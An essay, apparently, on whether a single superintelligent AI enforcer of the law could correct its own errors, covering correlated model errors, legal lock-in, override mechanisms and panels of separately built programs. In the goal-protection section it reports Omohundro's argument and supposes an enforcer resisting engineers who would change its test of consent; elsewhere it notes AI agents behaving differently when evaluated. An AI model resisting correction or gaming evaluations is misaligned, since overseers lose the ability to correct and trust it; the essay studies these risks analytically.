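All these figures depend on how much agreement we should expect from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that there is no neutral answer. Garg also co-wrote the study of multiple-choice tests, so this is partly a criticism of his earlier work.

Two models' errors can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95% of those right, while the other half are hard, and each gets 45% right. Each model is still right 70% of the time overall. Even if only difficulty connects their errors, both will now be wrong on about 15% of questions, and their errors will have a correlation of about 0.3.

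Kim and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong. But they assume that models are equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers to a question, which is rarely true. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two sets of test results and allowed for the difficulty of each possible answer. Most of the apparent correlations then shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative.

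This does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by starting with only OpenAI's models, which seemed hardly correlated. When they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look correlated. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any correlation.

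The history of *Plessy* shows why this matters. From the votes of white American judges between 1896 and 1930 alone, we might conclude that segregation was a hard question that independent judges happened to get wrong. The question would look less hard if we added the views of the New Orleans citizens' committee, and the judges would appear to share a bias.

The right remedy depends on why every member of a panel got a ruling wrong, though the reason makes little difference to the people living under it. If the models fail because they are alike, a different kind of model could catch the error. If the question is hard for any reasoner with the available evidence, adding different models will not help much, and the panel needs better evidence.

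### From these models to a superintelligence

The finding that more accurate models share more errors is not enough to predict that superintelligent systems would share nearly all of theirs. Most models in the correlation studies are a year or more old and much weaker than the best current ones. The trend could continue because the remaining errors would come from sources that every developer uses. It could also stop, for example if later systems learn more from their own experiments and less from human writing.

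This method can also measure errors only where someone knows the right answer, whether that is the test's authors, the parties to a contract, or anyone who waited to see how a forecast turned out. A superintelligent enforcer would be most valuable, and most dangerous, on questions whose answers nobody knows. It might get every checkable question right and still be seriously wrong about some moral questions. Its perfect score would then make people more likely to trust its wrong answers.

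The legal experiments have a similar gap, because a model that plays a judge in one invented case has no power, no earlier rulings to defend and no communities that depend on those rulings. Katz and Zamir's models also changed their approach completely when the instructions changed, so GPT-4o's formalism is weak evidence of how a future enforcer would decide cases.

### Copies that learn from each other

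A superintelligent enforcer might run as many copies, at least because it would have many disputes to hear at once. The copies could then learn errors from each other, as well as share errors from their common training. Begin and colleagues tested something close to this by having ten copies of Llama debate the answers instead of betting on them. They instructed some of the copies to work against the truth.

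The group of ten copies was right 74% of the time when one copy was misleading, 67% when five were, and 44% when nine were, which is slightly worse than guessing. A betting market with nine misleading copies out of ten was right 60% of the time. Begin and colleagues think misleading arguments spread faster than the honest copies could correct them.

An enforcer's copies would presumably not try to mislead each other, and an honest mistake might spread differently from deliberate deception. But if one copy's bad ruling became a precedent for the rest, they might follow it even where they would have decided otherwise, much as the justices who had doubts in *Gobitis* went along with Frankfurter. Copies that had never seen the ruling would probably review it better than copies that had cited it for years.

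## Arguments over whether a single superintelligent enforcer could correct itself

Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligent enforcer, so the dispute over whether one could correct itself rests mostly on argument. Pessimists stress that every copy of a program makes the same mistakes, and that an AI could hold the same values for longer than any human institution has lasted. Optimists stress that human judges correct themselves badly, and think a machine would be free of the pride and tiredness that make it harder for them. Each side is right about some errors. Great intelligence should help a lot with factual errors and somewhat with misapplied rules, but perhaps very little with mistaken values.

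### How software hardens the law

When a trial judge makes a mistake, the damage is mostly limited to the people in that case. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that this changes when one program does the work of many judges, because scaling up the program scales up its errors. The errors may also be hard to find. Some programs are too complex for even their designers to trace how they reached a result, and companies can refuse to disclose details as trade secrets. (The contrast is weaker for supreme courts, whose errors already bind every court below them.)

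Crootof's larger worry is what she calls technological-legal lock-in. Human courts update as judges learn and are replaced. Once officials translate a rule into code, it no longer updates automatically. Someone has to notice that the rule is out of date, pay for retraining, and overcome any lobby that benefits from the current version.

Code is also less visible than a statute. Crootof compares it to the highways, railway tracks and zoning rules that American communities used after 1948 to keep Black and white residents apart. The layout still separates people, but it is easy to forget that someone designed it, and the separation now looks like a matter of choice.

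She was writing mainly about systems in which a human judge can override the program, and she doubts that overrides would solve the problem. Designers intend overrides for unusual cases. When social attitudes change, many decisions start to seem unfair, so no single one looks like an exception that deserves an override.

Parts of this argument are out of date. In 2019 Crootof could reasonably say that AI adapts poorly to new situations and that a general-purpose AI judge was infeasible, but a superintelligence would by definition not have that weakness. It also wouldn't need a budget to revise a rule, but it would still need to see a reason to, and few people complain about a rule that everyone has come to regard as natural. Crootof also accepts that lock-in can be useful, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. The right to leave a community may be worth locking in.

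### Shared models and perfect enforcement

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) extends the worry from courts to the whole legal system. Developers will probably build most legal AI by adapting a handful of general-purpose base models. An AI that drafts legislation and another that decides cases could then share the same values and blind spots, which Kolt calls a "legal monoculture". This would make legislative overrides less useful, because a legislature that relies on the same model as the court would probably misread the statute too.

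Kolt's other main concern is perfect enforcement. Human officials miss many violations, but AI agents might detect and punish even the most minor ones. Kolt warns that this could obstruct legal reform as well as civil disobedience, because people who want to challenge a law might face punishment before a court could hear them.

Many American legal challenges began with someone breaking the rule in question, as Homer Plessy and the Gobitas children did. Reliable enforcement did not keep either case out of court, and Plessy needed to be arrested to have a case. The greater danger to such challenges is a penalty so fast and severe that nobody dares to bring a test case, or a system that makes the violation physically impossible. If the carriage door had stayed locked when Plessy tried to board, he might have had nothing to appeal. Perfect prevention would also deprive the enforcer of evidence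 about what happens when people ignore the rule.

An AI that helps write or enforce the law can influence the rules that apply to itself. Kolt's example is the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude. The document lists several Claude models as authors alongside five employees. A single enforcer would have much more of this influence, since it would interpret any rule about when people may correct it. Kolt adds that disabling an agent more capable than humans may be impossible in practice.

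### Values that last for millions of years

Even a court that nobody can overrule eventually changes, because its judges die. The longest-serving US Supreme Court justice, William Douglas, sat for 36 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this limit. They think AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

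Computers can keep exact copies of a text or an AI in many places and use the intact copies to repair damaged ones. If later versions of an AI seemed to be drifting, the institution could restart the original and ask it to judge them. Human institutions have no equivalent. The US Supreme Court has the exact words of the Fourteenth Amendment, but it cannot ask the people who wrote the amendment what they meant.

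This argument is that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely. An AI's values might also be less stable than the argument assumes. If they resemble human values, which seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, new experiences could shift them. The same technology could also preserve good values, including a commitment to hear challenges. But if Finnveden and colleagues are right, nobody can count on a bad enforcer to deteriorate over time.

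### The case for self-correction

The best case for an AI enforcer starts with the failings of human judges. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) argues that an AI judge need only be as good as the average candidate for the job. It points out that many human prejudices are systemic too, and can come from human nature, a shared culture, similar schooling, or the way politicians and voters select judges. The Supreme Court's unanimous reliance on *Plessy* in 1927 shows that the standard set by human judges is not high.

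An AI might also find it easier to admit a mistake. Volokh writes that judicial nominees usually refuse to say how they would decide a future case because they might later feel bound by the answer, but that a program presumably "wouldn't worry about losing face". That should also make it easier for a program to admit errors in its past rulings. Burrows suspected that British judges avoid saying openly that they are discarding a colleague's work, and a program without colleagues or vanity would not have this difficulty.

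People can also test a program in ways they cannot test a judge. Volokh suggests giving it the same case twice, changing only the race or sex of a witness, and making it forget the first version before it decides the second. If the answers differ and it cannot justify the difference, its designers can adjust it. But Kolt notes that AI agents often recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave differently, which makes such tests less informative.

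Finally, a superintelligence would not get tired or have to wait for someone to bring the right challenge. It could reconsider all its past rulings whenever it learned something relevant. It could also assign the review to copies that had never seen the original judgment.

How much repeated review would achieve depends on why the rulings were wrong. Suppose an enforcer has made 1,000 wrong rulings, and each review has an even chance of catching each error. If the reviews are independent, ten rounds will leave about one error. But if 400 of the rulings follow from a false premise that all the reviewing copies accept, ten rounds will leave about 401 errors, and further rounds will not remove those 400.

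In a footnote on a related problem, Volokh wonders whether AI judging would make appeals unnecessary, since there seems little point in having a decision "reviewed by much the same AI program". He also concedes that AI errors could be more serious than human ones, because a single program might decide all the cases in a jurisdiction, or even in the world.

Constant review also has a drawback. Kolt warns that AI agents could change legal rules so quickly that people would not know what the law was at a given time. If an enforcer revised the exit rule every night, nobody could plan a departure. It would therefore need some form of stare decisis, which would mean leaving some errors in place for stability, as human courts do.

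### Factual errors, misapplied rules and mistaken values

The optimists' case is strongest for factual errors. If the enforcer underestimates how much a factory's smoke harms people downwind, it could discover the mistake by installing better sensors, studying hospital records and comparing its predictions with what happened. Brandeis thought that most constitutional disputes depend on factual questions, and a tireless enforcer should be much better at answering them than a court that relies on whatever the parties submit. But uniform rules make some facts hard to learn. If every community charges the same exit fee, nobody can observe how people behave without one.

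The arguments are mixed on whether a single enforcer could correct its misapplication of rules. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit, some coding the letter of the law and others its intent. For the same driving, the letter-of-the-law programs issued an average of 498 tickets and the intent programs an average of 1.5. The letter-of-the-law programs also differed greatly from one another, because the programmers had to decide how much sensor error to allow and whether to count several violations close together as one.

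A review can easily check whether a program follows its own interpretation of the speed limit, but it is harder to check whether anyone wanted the program to issue 498 tickets. A superintelligence would probably be good at working out what legislators intended, so it should avoid most such mistakes. But sometimes legislators disagreed or had no definite intention. The enforcer then has to choose between readings, based partly on its own values.

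Mistaken values are the hardest to correct because the enforcer would use those same values to look for the mistake. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares an AI's training data to precedent, since both provide past examples that guide new decisions. If the comparison is right, a single enforcer's precedents would include both its own past judgments and its training data. It could overrule those judgments fairly easily, but it would review them by standards that came from its training, which it could not set aside in the same way.

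Intelligence might still help indirectly, because many moral errors depend on false beliefs. People who defended slavery were often wrong about the people they enslaved, and better information might have changed some of their minds. But others understood what they were doing and did not care enough. Many AI researchers think that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If so, learning more facts would not necessarily make an enforcer care about the right things.

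### An exit fee that counts as consent

Suppose a commune of 300 people charges members $20,000 to leave. Members own nothing individually, so a member who wants to leave cannot pay. She asks the enforcer to strike down the fee because the rules between communities forbid a community from keeping people without their consent.

An exit fee may be fair if, for example, it recovers some of what a community paid for someone's medical training. But suppose that this fee mainly traps people, and that the enforcer holds that a member consents to the commune's terms if she knew the conditions for leaving, the commune would have honoured them, and she stayed. She knew about the fee, the commune would have let her go if she had paid it, and she is still there, so the enforcer concludes that she consented and upholds the fee.

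A year later it reviews the ruling. It checks every record, interviews all 300 members and has a thousand new copies of itself consider the case independently. The copies all apply the same test and uphold the fee. Their agreement shows only that they applied the test correctly.

The test is also perverse, because the enforcer counts more members as consenting when the commune makes it harder to leave. If the fee were $1,000, perhaps 60 members would leave in a year, and the enforcer would count the remaining 240 as consenting. At $20,000, only three can afford to leave, so it counts 297.

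New information would change the ruling only if it affected one of the conditions in the test:

| New information | Does the ruling change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The commune hid the fee from new members | Yes | They did not know the conditions for leaving |
| The treasurer refuses payment from members who offer it | Yes | The commune does not honour its own terms |
| The founding agreement between communities banned fees above a month's income | Yes, if the enforcer had overlooked this | It misapplied the rule |
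| A typical member would need fifteen years to save the money | No | The test ignores whether members can afford to leave |
| In a confidential survey, 200 members say they would leave if it were free | No | The test counts what members do, not what they would prefer |
| A fifth of the members leave similar communes that charge nothing | No | The enforcer may even conclude that people are happier here |

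The last three facts would matter a great deal under a different test, such as whether members would accept the fee if they could leave today for free. Under that test, the survey alone would settle the case for most of the commune. The enforcer had all the information it needed but treated the most important part as irrelevant.

A superintelligence might discover the fault by noticing a contradiction. A kidnapped woman may know what ransom her captor wants and know that he would release her for it, but stay because she cannot pay. She meets every condition of the test, yet the enforcer presumably does not believe she has consented. The NAACP's lawyers made a similar argument when they used the Supreme Court's own demand for equality to challenge segregated graduate schools.

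But the enforcer could resolve the contradiction either by abandoning the test or by adding a condition that the person chose to enter. This condition would exempt the kidnapped woman and members born in the commune, but people who joined as adults would still have to pay. Reasoning can therefore correct some mistaken values, though how much it corrects depends on which other beliefs the enforcer is least willing to give up.

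A new human judge might bring a better test of consent and overturn the ruling at once, but might also have grown up with the old test, like the justices who inherited *Plessy*.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

A mistaken value might also persist because the enforcer resists changing it. Volokh thinks there is only a remote possibility that an AI judge would want to keep its position, and suggests that a ban on reappointment could deal with it. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and their goals unless their designers took steps to prevent it.

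Omohundro argued that an agent has a reason to refuse changes to its goals, even if it feels no vanity or fear. It chooses between actions by predicting their results and judging them by its current goals. If it let someone change those goals, it would then pursue something else, and its current goals would probably suffer. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to make it enjoy burning them. The agent would try to stop the arsonist because it can foresee what would happen to the books.

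The enforcer could reason about the exit fee in the same way. Suppose engineers propose to replace its test of consent, and it predicts that under the new test it would strike down the fees of forty communities. By its present test, the members of all forty have consented, so it would expect the change to cause forty injustices. It might understand exactly why the engineers disagree and still try to stop them. This could be disastrous. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, many researchers think that a self-improving AI could become so powerful that people could not stop it from achieving goals that differed from their own.

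Omohundro's argument implies that an AI would resist only corrections to its goals. Accurate beliefs help an agent pursue almost any goal, so it should welcome evidence that it has misjudged the effects of a factory's smoke. An enforcer's willingness to correct factual mistakes is therefore poor evidence that it would accept a correction to its values.

The argument is weaker for AI systems without clear and fixed goals, and it is uncertain whether future systems will have such goals. Omohundro also allowed for exceptions, such as when an agent's goals concern what its own goals should be. An enforcer that wanted above all to have the right values might accept a change if someone persuaded it that its current values were wrong.

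### Uncertainty and obedience

Designers might avoid the problem by making the enforcer uncertain about its goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows how this could work, using a mathematical model of a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot does not know exactly what the person wants, and the person chooses well, the robot does best by letting the person decide.

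The same reasoning applies to the fee. Suppose upholding a fair fee does 10 units of good, upholding one that traps people does 20 units of harm, and striking a fee down counts as zero. The enforcer can uphold the fee itself or let human reviewers decide.

| Enforcer's confidence that the fee is fair | Expected value if it upholds the fee alone | If it defers to reviewers who are always right | If it defers to reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time |
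|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.35 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

An enforcer that is 70% confident gains a lot by deferring, even to reviewers who sometimes make mistakes, but at 99% it does better to ignore them. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but an enforcer that is confidently wrong will ignore them too. The enforcer also has to be uncertain about the right question. If it is unsure whether members knew about the fee but certain of its test of consent, it will ask people for facts and never ask whether the test is any good.

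Another approach is to build an AI that accepts correction whether or not it agrees, a property researchers call corrigibility. *The Selfish Machine* gives some reason to think this is possible. In response to the fear that competition between AIs will favour selfish ones, it points out that developers can deliberately select for docility, obedience and non-aggression, much as people did when breeding domestic animals. It accepts that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

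Selection works only on behaviour that developers can observe. If an AI recognises tests and behaves well during them, developers may select for good behaviour in tests rather than docility. An obedient enforcer's conduct also depends on whoever gives it orders. Kolt worries that companies and authoritarian governments could use AI enforcement for their own ends. Even well-meaning people may share the error they are supposed to correct. In 1896 most white Americans would have told an obedient enforcer to uphold segregation.

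### What people would want on reflection

An enforcer could aim at what people would want after much more thought, instead of acting on its own present values or those of its correctors. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed such a target for a very powerful AI. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes the formula, in which the AI would predict what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to being the people we would like to be. The extrapolation is coherent to the extent that most people's improved wishes would agree.

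Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the conditions: people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it could, consider all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Its example of likely agreement is that nearly everyone would still not want an AI to turn them into paperclips.

This is the most promising answer to the problem of shared values, because it allows for the possibility that almost everyone alive is wrong. White passengers might have rejected segregation in 1896 if they had really understood what it did to Black passengers and had been more like the people they wished they were. This answer could also make goal protection useful. If an enforcer protected its aim of doing what people would want on reflection, it would have a reason to discard its test of consent when it found that people would reject the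 test.

However, the enforcer has to predict these wishes, and nobody else could check whether it had predicted them correctly. It also has to decide what counts as an improvement. A devout member of the commune may wish she were more obedient to its elders, and it is unclear whether the enforcer should extrapolate from that wish or treat it as a product of her upbringing. People in very different communities might also never agree about exit fees, however long they reflected. The enforcer would then have no coherent wish to follow and would need some other rule.

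Arbital recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident they can align an AI on a complicated target. Yudkowsky did not expect his first version to last. He joked that the paper should not become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days. An enforcer that locked in the first version would have missed the improvement.

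The enforcer could also repeat its error in the exit-fee case when it extrapolates what the commune's members would want on reflection, because it would have to rely partly on how they behave now. If it took 297 of them staying as evidence that they wanted to stay, it would predict that they would approve of the fee, and it would uphold the fee again.

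## Possible substitutes for generational turnover

When one judge replaces another, someone who did not help make the old rulings can review them. Lawyers also have a reason to raise settled questions again, because the answers may now be different. The former judge can no longer vote to keep the old rule. A substitute for turnover would therefore have to supply a fresh view of old decisions, an occasion to reconsider them, and a power to change them that the original decision-maker cannot veto.

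Turnover often supplies only some of these three things: an occasion to review past rulings, a fresh view of them, and a power independent of the judges who made them. By 1921 none of the justices who decided *Plessy* remained on the Court to protect it, but their successors saw it much as they had. Justices who time their retirement can also influence who will review their work. A single enforcer could reread all its rulings as often as it liked, but a fresh view and an independent power would be much harder to arrange.

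### Override by another body

An override lets others reverse a court's decision without the court's consent. The strongest kind in the United States is a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The time this takes has varied from months to decades. In 1793 the Supreme Court let a citizen of one state sue another state, and the Eleventh Amendment ended such suits two years later. In December 1970 the Court held that Congress could not lower the voting age to 18 for state elections, and the Twenty-sixth Amendment lowered it about six months later. But after the Court held in 1875 that citizenship did not entitle women to vote, the Nineteenth Amendment took another 45 years.

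Both of the quick amendments corrected rulings that had inconvenienced the states. The 1793 ruling exposed them to claims for unpaid debts, and the 1970 ruling would have made them keep separate voter rolls for federal and state elections. Ratification is usually up to state legislatures, and they had a strong reason to act quickly. By contrast, most of the women harmed by the 1875 ruling could not vote for the legislators who had to correct it.

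Congress can correct a misreading of a statute by an ordinary vote. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, found 275 rulings that Congress had overridden. They counted a statute as an override if it rejected a ruling outright, would have changed the ruling's result, or changed the ruling's consequences for later cases.

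The large majority of these overrides updated old policy rather than correcting the Court, often with support from both parties and sometimes decades after the ruling. A minority were what Christiansen and Eskridge call restorative, meaning that Congress believed the Court had abandoned an earlier legislative commitment. In 2007, for example, the Court held that Lilly Ledbetter had complained too late about unequal pay, because the deadline ran from her employer's original pay decisions. Justice Ginsburg invited Congress in her dissent to correct the ruling, and it did so in 2009.

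Congress also needed help finding the rulings to override. The Justice Department or another federal agency was noticeably involved in 70% of the overrides, and its view prevailed in three-quarters of those. An assembly of communities that could override a single AI enforcer would face far more rulings, so it would need expert staff who did not rely on the same AI.

Even a well-informed legislature may correct the wrong rulings. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, which covers 1946 to 1990, found that Congress overrides rulings it disagrees with ideologically. An override is therefore evidence that the legislature wanted something different, but only weak evidence that the court made a mistake. But overrides did not simply favour one party or the already powerful. Christiansen and Eskridge found that women and minorities did better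 in Congress than in the Court, and that conservative policies did almost as well as liberal ones.

Overrides can also become rare. They peaked in the 1990s and fell steeply after 1998. Christiansen and Eskridge agreed with another scholar, Richard Hasen, that party polarisation was the likely cause, but SCOTUSblog reports that they expected pressure from agencies, states and interest groups to revive overrides. They also said the decline was probably lasting if Congress did not override *Vance v. Ball State University*, a 2013 decision that narrowed protection against harassment at work, before the decade ended, and Congress did not do so.

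Congress sometimes answers constitutional rulings with a statute too. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* reports a count of 41 rulings against federal laws under Chief Justice Rehnquist, of which Congress overrode 12 (29%), compared with fewer than 10% of rulings on statutes. Emenaker's *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides* argues that people fear an all-powerful judiciary partly because they wrongly believe policy-making stops once a court has ruled. Emenaker is right, but a new statute usually has to work around the Court's reading of the Constitution. In 1995 the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. When Congress passed the ban again the next year, it left the Court's view of federal power in place and limited the ban to guns that had moved between states or otherwise affected interstate commerce.

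Christiansen and Eskridge suggest a way to speed up overrides. If six justices certified that a statutory question deserved Congress's attention, and the relevant committees reported a bill, both houses would have to vote on it without a filibuster. An enforcer could similarly certify doubtful rulings to a human assembly. This would work well for rulings the enforcer doubted, but would do nothing about the exit fee, which it upheld with complete confidence. The assembly would therefore need the right to review any ruling, including those the enforcer had not certified.

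It would also need to check how the enforcer interpreted each override. Christiansen and Eskridge warn that when Congress adds a protection to one statute, courts may infer that similar statutes lack it. An enforcer with a mistaken test of consent could fully obey an override about exit fees and still apply that test to child custody, debts and shared property.

### Scheduled reconsideration

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and he concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that long. He anticipated the objection that each generation can repeal what it dislikes, and answered that factions and private interests make repeal too difficult.

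Madison replied in February 1790 that regular expiry would unsettle property and invite violent struggles whenever the laws were about to lapse. He also argued that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens from the dead, and so owe something in return. He was probably right about whole constitutions, and Jefferson's scheme never became law. But many individual statutes now have a sunset clause, which makes them expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them.

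A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless its supporters can assemble a majority to renew it, whereas an ordinary rule stays in force until its opponents can assemble one to repeal it. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, had a sunset clause. It expired in March 1801, on the last full day of President John Adams's term, without the Supreme Court ever having ruled on it.

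Renewal can also become a formality. In 2006 Congress renewed for 25 years a rule that some states, mostly southern, needed federal approval to change their voting laws. Congress could have used the renewal to reconsider which states the rule should cover, but it avoided that question, the hardest one, and kept a formula based on data from the 1960s and early 1970s. The Supreme Court struck the formula down in 2013, partly because the data were so old.

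Germany sets time limits on its constitutional judges instead of its rules. Since a reform in 1970, each of the 16 judges of the Federal Constitutional Court has served a single term of 12 years, or until age 68 if that comes first, so at least four seats fall vacant every three years on average. Judges cannot put off retirement for decades until a government they like is in power, and they cannot be reappointed. The same reform allowed them to publish dissents.

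New German judges still need a two-thirds vote in one of the two chambers of parliament. This favours moderate candidates whom several parties can accept, but it also limits how new their views will be. It can also cause deadlock, as in July 2025, when the Bundestag, the lower chamber, called off the election of three judges after support for one of them collapsed. A judge whose term has expired normally stays until a successor is chosen, so deadlock keeps the old judge in power. Designers who gave an enforcer a fixed term would also have to decide what happens if the term ends without an agreed successor. If the old system stays on until people agree, it has some reason to prefer that they never do. If it switches off when its term ends, nobody enforces the rules in the meantime.

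Alternatively, the enforcer could stay while human reviewers reconsider each of its rulings every 19 years. In the simple model of error and delay, an enforcer that errs in 1% of its rulings does as much harm as the human court if its errors last 145 years on average. To bring the average down to that, the reviewers would have to catch only about 13% of the remaining errors at each review. That seems achievable, unless the reviewers share some of the enforcer's errors and so never catch them.

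Review also creates errors, and as the enforcer improves, review has fewer errors to correct and more sound rulings to reject by mistake. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rulings are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the wrong ones but also reject 2% of the 990 right ones, they remove five errors and add about twenty. To remove more errors than they add, they would have to reject fewer than about one in 200 sound rulings. A later review may restore some of the sound rulings, but people would then have to change their plans twice. It would be safer for reviewers to concentrate on rulings that someone has challenged or that have had surprising effects.

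### Panels of separately built programs

Another possibility is to have several systems, built by teams that never talk to each other, decide each case. Engineers have tried this for ordinary software since the 1970s, under the name N-version programming. Different teams write programs to the same specification, the programs all run at once, and the majority answer is used. If the programs fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

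Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

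But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but this is not true at limited precision.

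Keeping the students apart did not prevent shared faults. The ones that Knight and Leveson first examined all occurred at both universities. Experience did not prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

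In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They varied the AI company, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had not found that ambiguity caused the shared failures in their experiment. If Ron and colleagues are right, a vague charter could mislead every member of a panel in the same way, even if the members were built differently.

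Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed an average of 387 times in a million tests, while three programs voting by majority failed an average of 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. The gain would have been far larger if the programs had failed independently, because trios would then have averaged less than one failure in a million tests.

Panels of AI judges also provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that the most accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. Kohli found that a nine-model panel was worth about two independent votes, and that no weighting of the judges could raise this to three.

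Hossain and colleagues add that the best voting method depends on whether most of the judges share an error or only a few do, and they recommend choosing a method by testing it on examples with trusted answers. There would be many such examples for rules between communities about river pollution, but few for rules about consent.

It may also be impossible to confirm that very reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible amount of testing can justify assuming independence in life-critical software, which must almost never fail. Shared failures would be too rare to count. Even years of agreement on test cases would not show that the superintelligent judges on a panel fail independently.

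Disagreement is more informative than agreement, and some engineers have designed systems that respond to it. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals. If their results differ, the signals turn red. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing flaps. If their results keep differing, the system disconnects, and backup procedures allow a safe landing.

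A panel of enforcers could follow the same principle by sending every split ruling to human reviewers. The minority would publish its reasons, as dissenting judges do, so the reviewers knew where to look. The panel would supply part of a fresh view, and the reviewers would supply an independent power. This would probably have helped in *Lochner*, which the Court decided five to four, but it would not have flagged the unanimous 1927 decision to apply *Plessy* to Mississippi's schools.

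### Models that make different mistakes

A correct dissent requires at least one member of the panel to get the case right. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the same problem in lending. If several banks train their models on the same data, they may all wrongly turn down the same applicant. The paper examines how far developers with only one dataset can reduce the chance that every model is wrong about the same person.

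The answer depends on where the mistakes come from. Suppose that one applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual group that always repays, and that the banks' shared data cover a thousand people. The chance that the data include nobody from the group is about 37%. If so, training more models on the same data will not reveal the group. With three thousand people the chance falls to 5%, and with seven thousand to about 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, collecting more data is necessary. They write that running many models then "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

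Other mistakes come from chance events in training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Training again on the same data, with new random choices, can then produce a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues show that, for a suitably stable training method and for most sets of data, the chance that all *k* models are wrong about a given case is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

Here q is the chance that a single model gets the case wrong, and ρ is an upper limit on how often new data would change its answer if the random choices stayed the same. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, three models will all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time. This guarantee holds for at least 90% of the datasets the developers might have drawn. The other datasets may mislead every model.

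The guarantee also requires q to be below one half. A model trained in 1896 on the writings of white American lawyers would probably not have met that condition on questions about segregation.

Developers can also divide the data among several models. If a model trained on one sample is wrong about a case 10% of the time, three models trained on three separate samples will all be wrong only 0.1% of the time. Separate samples make the models' errors independent, but each model sees less data and may be somewhat less accurate. Under idealised conditions, Cohen and colleagues find that two models trained on separate halves of the data often leave fewer shared failures than one model trained on all of it and used twice.

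These theorems concern yes-or-no questions with known answers, so they do not carry over directly to moral disputes. They do suggest that access to different evidence, such as the testimony of people who have left a commune or of children who grew up in one, matters more in a second enforcer than a different company or design. Dividing human writing between the enforcers at random would not give them sufficiently different evidence, because a prejudice found throughout that writing would appear in every part.

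### Several enforcers and the right to leave

Communities might avoid a single point of failure by having several enforcers, each with its own territory. None could veto the others, and people could compare the results. American states partly served this purpose. A few months after *Dred Scott*, Maine's highest court advised that free Black men could vote in federal elections there. Wisconsin's highest court had already declared the federal law on returning escaped slaves unconstitutional, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in 1859.

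In the Wisconsin case, an independent court acted on a fresh view, and a higher court then overruled it in favour of slavery. But without a higher court, Wisconsin and the slave states would have had no agreed way to settle whether a person who had escaped was free. This is a serious problem for rules *between* communities, since each side of a dispute could have its own enforcer. Treaties and arbitration might handle most such disputes, but the rest could end in conflict between two very powerful systems. If both enforcers came from the same model, the communities would have taken this risk and gained very little independence.

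People can also correct a bad rule by leaving the place where it applies. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970. In northern cities they could vote, which gave politicians of both parties a reason to care about civil rights. Leaving gave them a way out that did not depend on persuading a court, though it did not end segregation and took decades to have much political effect.

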